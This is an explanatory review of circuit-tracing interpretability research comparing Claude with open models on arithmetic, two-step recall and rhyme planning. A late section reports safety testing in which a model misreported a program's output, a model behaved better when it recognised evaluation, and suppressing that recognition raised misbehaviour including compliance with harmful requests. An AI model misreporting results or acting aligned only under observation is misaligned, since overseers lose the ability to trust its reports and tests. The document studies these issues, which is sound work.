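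But the individual parts look quite different. Some of the most influential features in the graph hardly depend on the start year, while others respond to only one or a few start years and look more like entries in a lookup table. The small-numbers feature ranked 14th of 137 for influence, but it pushes in the wrong direction for this task.

The parity feature is the strangest because it ranked sixth of 146 in its contribution to the answer "20", even though a war that began in an odd year need not end in an even one. In ordinary text, the feature is most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire's researchers suggest that it represents opposition in general. They measured only its direct contribution to each year's score, which doesn't establish how much GPT-2 depends on it.

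Both studies examined the same downloadable model, so neither access nor model size can explain these differences. One likely cause is that Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues averaged over many. A feature that responds only to 11 will look important when the war starts in 1711, and other start years may have such features of their own. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might remove some of the distracting features and produce a cleaner circuit.

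The other likely cause is the transcoder's training, which rewards it for keeping few features active. Lindsey and colleagues give this explanation for the narrowness of Goodfire's features in an August 2025 joint report on attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The graph did reveal relevant structure without the long series of patching experiments used to find the original circuit.

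### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

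The researchers call features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" lookup-table features, because they resemble entries in a memorised addition table. A model needs some intermediate step like this because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. The input to a feature is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, and the feature is active when the total is above zero. This means that

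input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

since both sides contain the same four contributions. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. A feature that is active for every sum equal to 5 would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6.

Interventions supported the claim that there are two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the wrong last digit but is about the right size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91.

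The same lookup-table feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which isn't what the graph shows.

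Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) by examining neurons in open models. They analysed Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers work out the answer. In the smaller Llama model, the circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough to produce correct answers.

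Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. For example, one is active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it and other neurons with different rules each add a little to the score of 158, the correct answer, which ends up with the highest score. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into recognisable types of rule. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because it is neither a general algorithm nor a list of memorised answers.

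This matches the Haiku graph well. Both studies found some parts that respond to approximate size, others that respond to final digits, and no single part that does the whole calculation. The agreement isn't fully independent, because Anthropic's researchers knew of the earlier study and used the same kind of plot to interpret their features. But the plots didn't affect which features the transcoder learned, so the match is still good evidence that similar heuristics exist in open models and Claude.

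Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers and arrived at a different picture. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that a number's representation resembles a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. They described each number *a* by nine values:

a, and then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

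Each value of T works like a clock with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Moving nine hours forward from 6 gives 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. The 100-hour clock gives 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

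To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers replaced its internal representation of one number with the helix for another and measured how much this raised the logit of the answer that the new number would give. The helix, which contains only nine values, raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the new number's full representation. An approximation using the nine main directions of variation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than the main directions on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it isn't a complete description of how these models represent numbers.

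Both open-model studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the contrast between heuristics and clocks can't come from using different models. The two descriptions may both be correct. Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the information those neurons read and write is arranged. For instance, a neuron that is active for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6 responds to one stretch of the ten-hour clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to model the inputs to individual neurons using the helix. But the fit isn't perfect, and some important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't correspond to positions on any of these clocks.

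Attribution graphs of addition don't show a helix, possibly because transcoders "shatter" it. According to Lindsey and colleagues' joint report, training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not for preserving its shape.

On the ten-hour clock, for example, the model can record any position with two values, a cosine and a sine. The position for 6 is about (−0.81, −0.59). Transcoder features can't be negative, so recording these coordinates would take four features, one for each direction along each axis, and usually two would be active at once. A transcoder could instead learn ten features, one for each position, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second option, and a transcoder with millions of features has room for it.

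The ten features reproduce the model's output just as well, but they look unrelated. The list doesn't show that 6 lies between 5 and 7, or that adding a number means rotating around a circle. A lookup table is then the natural way to connect one set of features to the next, whether or not the model uses one.

Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem for Haiku's character count by studying the geometry directly. For addition, the published graphs can't show whether Haiku has a helix too. Finding out would require analysing many sums at once, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, instead of tracing one.

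### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other is a memorised link from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the intermediate step in several ways. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features active, but Haiku no longer answered with a capital. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't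 US states, though some needed stronger interventions.

Outsiders couldn't repeat this on Haiku, but they could soon try it on other models. On 29 May 2025, two months after the Haiku study, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, free software for producing attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the software to Michael Hanna, who had also led the greater-than study, and Mateusz Piotrowski, both participants in the company's fellowship programme. Decode Research added the method to its website, Neuronpedia, so that people could make graphs without writing code.

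The first models studied with circuit-tracer were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, both much smaller than today's leading open models. The Gemma graphs initially used transcoders Google DeepMind had already published. Later versions of the software supported models with up to 14 billion parameters. According to Hanna and colleagues' paper on the software, the largest model in earlier open-source work of this kind had 2 billion.

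The same paper reproduces the Dallas experiment in Gemma-2-2B. The model's graph also contained Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", and the Oakland version contained California features. The researchers set the Texas features to −4 times their normal activation and the California features to 10 times theirs.

| Next word | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
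| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |

Lindsey and colleagues add in their joint report that Gemma, like Haiku, has shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. Two models from different developers therefore combine the two-step route with a shortcut. This is strong evidence that the circuit isn't unique to Claude or to models as capable as Haiku.

As with Haiku's antonym features, such strong interventions show that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it compared with the shortcut. The reproduction also wasn't fully independent, because two of its four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, had worked on the original study. But the software and the model are both public, so anyone can check the result.

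Hanna and colleagues also reproduced part of the earlier work on languages. Gemma normally continues a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport in Spanish, but suppressing its Spanish features made it continue in English.

### Less "exciting" mechanisms in small models

By the time of the joint report, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. The report concludes that other groups had reproduced many of the original findings, but that the behaviours and mechanisms they found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

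The report attributes the difference to the use of small models, so this judgement doesn't show that open models in general have duller circuits. The researchers were working with models of at most 4 billion parameters and had to choose tasks those models could do. They couldn't study how a model diagnoses preeclampsia, for example, if the model didn't know what the condition was. They were still extending the tools to larger models.

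Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, continues sentences that begin "Because the suspect changed the file". If the next words are "he was arrested", the file is what the suspect changed, but if they are "was discarded", the file is the subject of a new clause. Llama has features that track where a clause ends and which word is the subject, and changing these features altered how it continued the sentence.

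## Do open models plan their rhymes as Claude does?

Most open models that researchers have tested don't plan rhymes the way Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to. Haiku seems to pick a rhyming word before it starts a line and then write towards it. Open models can usually carry the sound of a rhyme forward from the previous line, but only two of those tested clearly hold it at the line break, as Haiku does. The evidence is mixed on whether they shape the rest of the line around the rhyme. These results don't show that the Haiku finding is wrong, because the tests weren't run on Haiku.

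### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme and make sense. A model could improvise, writing whatever fits and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads to it.

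The researchers traced the attribution graph back from "rabbit" and found an important group of features at the newline token before the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether it mattered at which token they intervened in Claude. At one token after another, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. The last word of the line changed only when they intervened at the newline before it.

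The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the wording to suit "habit" and wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit".

The researchers then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. For example, it normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

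"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the 70% figure measures how well an added word can control the end of a line, not how often Haiku plans a rhyme by itself. The evidence for such planning is weaker, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Either their transcoder missed these features in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also points out that the study doesn't report how strongly the researchers steered the features.

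### What counts as planning?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning as planning that a model does internally, without writing it out. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the very next token.
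2. **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word or concept.

In the couplet, choosing "rabbit" at the newline is forward planning, and choosing "like a starving" to lead up to "rabbit" is backward planning. Forward planning can occur without backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and blocking that representation might stop it from producing "Austin". But the model can predict "is" without representing the capital, so "is" isn't evidence of backward planning.

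Both conditions require evidence of causation, which much of the earlier research didn't provide. Researchers often trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a future word from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that word, but the model may not use it. For example, if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict numbers far ahead even though the task needs no planning.

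Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated the problem by asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. The researchers then replaced everything the model had computed at that token with values from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal didn't point to a particular one either. For example, one sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives fit many animals.

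### Planning one word ahead

Some open models meet both conditions on simple tasks. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to output "a" or "an" before it names the profession. Hanna and Ameisen studied this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders and attribution graphs. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is", and they activated features for saying "an".

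This ability grew with model size. The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When the researchers set the planning features to zero, "an" became less likely in cases the models had got right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely in cases they had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on cases that needed "a".

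The planning features must act mostly through later features, because their effect became much weaker when the researchers changed them while holding all the other features fixed. This counts against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an".

A second task began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models correctly continued with "is", while smaller ones tended to subtract correctly but choose the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". A similar test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" worked poorly, mainly because the models had few active planning features.

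In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found the same kind of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For instance, steering a model's answer from "elephant" towards "whale" also made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an". This worked even in the smallest models, perhaps because each prompt included examples of both articles.

A single model can also plan in some cases and improvise in others. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examined programming problems that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The model had to write a comma after the list's name and then an instruction containing the number 1. When the researchers suppressed features for that later "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma,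 and the program failed its test. The model improvised on other problems, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising on successive tokens of the same problem.

### Where does a model keep the rhyme?

A couplet requires planning over a longer distance. The most specific part of the Haiku finding is the location, so outside researchers have compared the newline with the last word of the first line. The last word is the easier test to pass, because a model that improvises by looking back for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line would also change its answer if someone altered its internal representation of that word.

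Maar and colleagues tested both places with steering vectors. To move a model from rhymes with "sing" to rhymes with "light", they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for lines rhyming with "light" − average activation for lines rhyming with "sing")

and added the result to the residual stream at one token in one layer. They covered ten families of rhymes and generated 1,000 couplets for each pair of families. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, usually producing the new rhyme about as often as the model had produced the original one. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

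In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and activation patching on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes predicted the rhyming word from the newline more accurately in larger models. In Gemma-3, probes at the newline were more accurate than probes at the next token by 0.11 in the smallest model and by 0.38 in the largest.

Patching showed which models used this information. Ma and Rui gave a model the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and replaced its state at one token with the state from the same line ending in "fear". They counted how often the model's second line rhymed with "fear". The results below are averages over five such pairs of lines, with the token patched in every layer at once.

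| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed the rhyme information moving from the last word to the newline. Patching the last word worked in early layers but mostly stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. The newline effect peaked in layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

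With path patching, the method used to find the GPT-2 name circuit, Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching all five made 57% of lines take the new rhyme, 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

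The result comes from only five pairs of lines, and the peak effect ranged from 40% to 90% across them. A separate test with steering vectors, which used much more data, gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family. But both tests measured only the final rhyme, so they support forward planning but don't show whether backward planning occurs.

Gemma-3-27B can use either the newline or the last word to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to one of them, the model still rhymed well, but it didn't when they blocked both.

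Jacopin looked for the newline effect in four smaller base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. Each prompt was a poem that stopped just before its final word. Steering changed the rhyme only when applied at or next to the last token of the prompt. Steering at any newline had no effect on the rhyme.

That prompt left the model no line to plan, so Jacopin repeated the test with poems that stopped at the last newline. Steering at the newline didn't redirect the rhyme in this test, which covered 8,640 generated lines, including unsteered ones for comparison. Instead, the added word usually appeared immediately after the newline. When that word was "around", Gemma-2-2B began 703 of 720 lines with it. One of those lines, "Around the town, she went about", kept the poem's original rhyme.

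Jacopin ran a final test on Gemma-2-2B without a transcoder. The test used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before the newline, and replaced the newline's state in one poem with its state from the other. A rhyme for the other poem's word appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. The two newline states differed, so they carried some information about the previous word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

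### Do earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Nainani and colleagues gave the chat version of Gemma-2-2B the same carrot line that Haiku had completed. The model answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to a future word and tested the effect of suppressing them. They counted the result as evidence of planning only if suppression changed the next token, changed at least one token in between and removed the future word from the output.

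No feature passed, because those that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step. At that step, features for the sound of "it" seemed to combine with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", to produce the word. Gemma-2-2B therefore appears to have improvised the rhyme rather than planned it, although the evidence comes from one poem and one small model.

Maar and colleagues tested more broadly whether models prepare for a rhyme. After a model had written a couplet, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish the second line again. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model had chosen the earlier words of the second line to set up the rhyme, it should often pick a word that rhymes with "brick" even without seeing the first line.

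All 23 models chose the right rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one. For example, when steered towards rhymes with "pain", Gemma-2-9B replaced "every trick" with "sun and rain".

Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result from Qwen3. Given 985 first lines, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Its attribution graphs suggested that it started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and copy the sound to be rhymed.

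Then, at the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed too. To test whether the new wording suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line. With steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the new wording hadn't made it more likely.

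Both teams studied Qwen3 models, so their results probably disagree because their tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the second line's wording as the only clue to the rhyme, and even slight preparation for the rhyme would show up there. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, which may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme regardless of the second line's wording.

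However, Maar and colleagues' test doesn't show how early the preparation began. A model that settled on "night" just in time to write "in the night" could pass. Hanna and Ameisen found this pattern in some graphs, where a feature for saying "night" was active before the phrase was complete. They strengthened such features while the models continued ordinary stories. In the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

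The attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B also seem to act late. Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four couplets, giving only these heads the outputs they had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. But the heads usually made a significant difference only towards the end of the second line. Together, these results suggest that open models prepare for a rhyme over a few words more often than over a whole line.

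### Planning a sound or planning a word

Haiku's features represented particular words, "rabbit" and "habit". Most of the open-model experiments changed the rhyme family, and planning a rhyme family is less specific than planning a word. A model could plan to end on something that rhymes with *light* without choosing between "night" and "bright".

Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night" at the newline of one poem. They could change a word's probability by at most 20 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 percent in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop as models grow, which would fit the Haiku result, but two models and one poem are too few to establish a trend.

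### Why the open-model results don't refute the original

None of the outside studies repeated Anthropic's experiment with only the model changed.

| Study | Largest model tested for rhyming | Main tools | What the researchers tried to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | Specific words |
| Nainani and colleagues | 2 billion parameters | Sparse autoencoders | Specific words |
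| Maar and colleagues | 32 billion | Steering vectors | Mostly rhyme families |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 14 billion | Per-layer transcoders, 163,840 features per layer | Rhyme sounds |
| Ma and Rui | 70 billion | Probes and patching | Rhyme families |
| Jacopin | 2.6 billion | Cross-layer transcoders and patching | Specific words and their rhymes |

Size is the most obvious difference. Haiku is probably much larger than the models Jacopin tested, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed its size, so Jacopin's estimate of two to three orders of magnitude is a guess. In the broader studies, larger models also tended to plan more.

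But size can't be the whole explanation, since the newline matters in Gemma-2-9B and not in Llama-3.1-70B. Something about the Gemma models' design or training must contribute. Tokenization may play a part, since Gemma treats a comma and the newline after it as two tokens while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them, but it can't be enough on its own because the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and show no newline effect. Training after the initial stage may also matter, as Maar and colleagues found that chat models generally scored higher on planning than their base versions.

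Transcoder width matters in the studies that used features, because a narrower transcoder may have no feature for a planned word. Jacopin's transcoders for Gemma and Llama had between 426,000 and 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million for Haiku's, and even Haiku's showed none for a planned word in about half the poems. Width can't explain the negative patching results, which didn't depend on a transcoder.

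The researchers also chose their features differently. Anthropic's team traced backwards from "rabbit" to features that had contributed to it. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, having no software for computing attribution graphs with these transcoders. Such features may be good at making a model say a word immediately but poor at representing a word it will use later. That would explain why so many lines began with "Around". Jacopin fairly describes the result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation".

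### Why they don't confirm it either

The best outside support for Anthropic's account comes from Gemma-3-27B. Two teams, using different methods, found that the newline helps determine the model's rhyme several words later. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible by showing that a language model can use a line break this way, but it doesn't show that Haiku does. Nobody has shown, either, that Gemma-3-27B chooses a particular word at the newline and builds a whole line around it.

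Someone with access to Haiku could easily run a direct check by swapping its newline state between two poems, which wouldn't require a transcoder or a choice of features. But Haiku's weights are private, and so is the transcoder behind the original graphs. Outsiders can't try other steering strengths or investigate the poems in which Anthropic found no planned words. Maar and colleagues state that others can't independently reproduce the findings.

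The follow-up work shares some researchers with the original Haiku study, so it isn't entirely separate. Emmanuel Ameisen also worked on the Qwen3 study, and Callum McDougall is also an author of "What's the Plan?".

### How the papers describe one another

Some of these papers make the evidence sound more settled than it is. Jacopin writes that Hanna and Ameisen "reproduce rhyme planning on Qwen3 models with CLTs" (cross-layer transcoders). Hanna and Ameisen's abstract says that although models often identify a rhyme in advance, "even large models seldom plan far ahead". Their appendix specifies per-layer transcoders, not CLTs. Anyone relying on Jacopin's summary would think that an open model had already passed the test using Anthropic's method.

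Ma and Rui make a different mistake when they write that researchers have applied transcoder circuits only to closed models such as Haiku, even though their own paper cites the Qwen3 study.

The broadest claims also appear to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present from 1 billion parameters, while Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning "is not universal". Maar and colleagues rely largely on average effects over thousands of generated lines, so a small tendency to prepare for a rhyme is enough to count as planning. Nainani and colleagues count it as planning only if suppressing a specific set of features changes the next token, alters the words leading up to the planned word, and removes the planned word itself. A model could therefore pass the first test and fail the second on the same couplet.

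## What could be done only inside a developer, and what only with open weights?

Some circuit research needs one particular closed model, such as the missing test of Haiku's rhymes. Most of the published work on Claude needed a capable model, a large computing budget and a team of engineers, which organizations other than developers can also have. Only developers have access to the model before its release, the snapshots saved during its training, and the data and rewards that shaped it. Open weights let anyone who doubts a published circuit load the same model and check.

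### Tracing wrong answers before release

Anthropic now uses attribution graphs in some of its safety testing before it launches a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, describes two cases.

In the first, a program returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 told the user that the program had returned 491. In an early look at the model's features, the researchers found some related to deception, so they investigated whether the model was lying.

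The attribution graph pointed to a more innocent cause. Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it ran the program. When it stated the result, two mechanisms competed. One attended to the program's output, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. The other attended to the model's own earlier result, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active, and this second mechanism determined the answer.

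Features for deception became active after the model wrote 491. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of Claude trained to describe activations in words. For the token after "491", it produced "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't inserted the number to deceive, but had then recognised that its report was misleading.

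The second case came from training. Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that a triangle's area was 24 and then wrote 48, with growing signs of distress, until it gave 48 as its final answer. The researchers traced "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. Training had rewarded 48 because the problem's answer key wrongly listed it. Someone with only the weights could have found this feature, but would have needed the answer key to know where it came from.

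Both findings changed the diagnosis, which matters because lying, relying too much on the model's own arithmetic, and a faulty answer key each need a different remedy. Neither finding seems to have changed the release, since Anthropic says none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it observed affected its decision to deploy. Each finding also rests on a graph of a single episode, so it doesn't show how often the same cause produces the same mistake.

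### Snapshots, rewards and live training

Developers can also compare a model with earlier versions of itself. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from the later stages of training, checked that it still worked on other snapshots, and looked for the features whose activity had changed most. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active in tests of honesty, and features for AI in science fiction had become less active in tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic found nothing especially worrying among these changes, but in the same comparison for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, features representing the idea of being evaluated had become much more active.

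That increase mattered because a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Sonnet 4.5 appeared very well aligned in testing. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented being evaluated, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

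Suppressing one such direction in Opus 4.6 moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mostly by making the model more likely to go along with users' harmful requests or with harmful instructions. The rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero in three separate tests, including one designed to elicit blackmail. These experiments use directions rather than circuits, so they show that a representation influences behaviour but not the steps by which it does so.

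Anthropic can also watch features during training. It estimates that a feature for panic and anxiety was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score. This monitoring requires access to the training run, which downloading the finished model doesn't provide.

The graphs are one of several tools. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, reports that the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, included a sparse autoencoder and gradient-based estimates of which features affected the output. These methods identify important features without tracing the full path between them.

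### How much of this needs a closed model?

Researchers could do many of the same things on open models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025 describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the questions came with a statement that the user meant to do harm.

Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature in a way that reduced attention to the correct option. Steering against that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is more informative than a graph that holds attention fixed, because it explains why the heads stopped attending to the right answer. But the questions are easy to write and many open chat models refuse harmful requests, so an outside team could run the whole experiment on one of those models and would need access to Haiku only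 to draw conclusions about Haiku.

The same goes for the model with a hidden goal. Outsiders would need to supply their own training documents, which could be an advantage because they could then publish them.

Public training snapshots further narrow the gap between developers and outside researchers. Tigges and colleagues used Pythia's 154 snapshots to track attention heads as they took on and lost roles in the name task. Pythia's training data and recipe are also public, so Şahin and colleagues could retrain a model without most of the signal for copying. Most downloadable models come with neither the snapshots nor the data and recipe. A small model with a public training history is often more useful for studying how circuits form than a much larger one with only its final weights.

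Work therefore has to be done inside a developer only when it concerns what a specific closed model does, why its training made it do that, or whether to release it.

### What outsiders have done with public weights

Public weights have mattered most when someone disagreed with an earlier result. Miller and colleagues had GPT-2 small and the original code's conventions to work from, so they could show that the name circuit's 87% score depended on the details of the test. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from 12 models and found that few-shot learning mostly survived in the larger ones. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to run a comparable check on a Claude graph.

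Open weights also let researchers compare model families. Ma and Rui found that the line break influences rhymes in Gemma-3-27B but has almost no effect in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. A developer that studied only its own models might easily have mistaken either result for a general fact about language models.

Outside groups have also reimplemented the method. Besides circuit-tracer, Lindsey and colleagues list EleutherAI's separate library, Attribute, and Goodfire's internal implementation. Independent code guards against the kind of software bug that led Elhage and colleagues to correct one of their diagrams, but not against errors in the basic assumptions of attribution graphs, which all the versions share.

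Some findings on small models raise questions that also apply to Claude. When a model has to rhyme with "bent", for example, its active features include a proper rhyme feature and others for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". It isn't clear whether the model combines several rough guesses or the transcoder has split one rhyme into several features. On an open model, a researcher can train another transcoder and see whether the separate features remain.

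Teaching depends almost entirely on open models, and many people still learn circuit tracing on GPT-2, seven years after its release. The joint report came with a two-part video course, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, and Neuronpedia lets people produce graphs without any hardware of their own. Individuals continue to build on this work. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes replacing both the attention and the MLP layers of GPT-2 with transcoders, using separate ones for where heads attend and for what they copy. The transcoders for where heads attend had roughly 10 to 20 features active per token.

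Neuronpedia had more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. That is evidence that people used the tool, but it is a poor measure of how much they discovered. Many of the graphs probably came from people trying the tool once, and a graph is only a hypothesis until someone follows it up with an intervention.

### What does a transcoder cost?

Access to weights is of limited use without the money to analyse them. Ablating heads in GPT-2 small costs very little, but a cross-layer transcoder is itself a large network. In an appendix, Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training one for two open Gemma 2 models. The table adds a run that outsiders carried out, reported by Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) in *CLT-Forge*, and the largest run for Haiku. An H100 is an Nvidia processor that many AI developers use.

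| Model | Transcoder features | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (Draye and colleagues) | 1 million | 300 million | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 16 billion | Undisclosed |

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the first run costs about $400, the second about $600 and the third about $11,500. A university group can afford any of these if it doesn't need many attempts.

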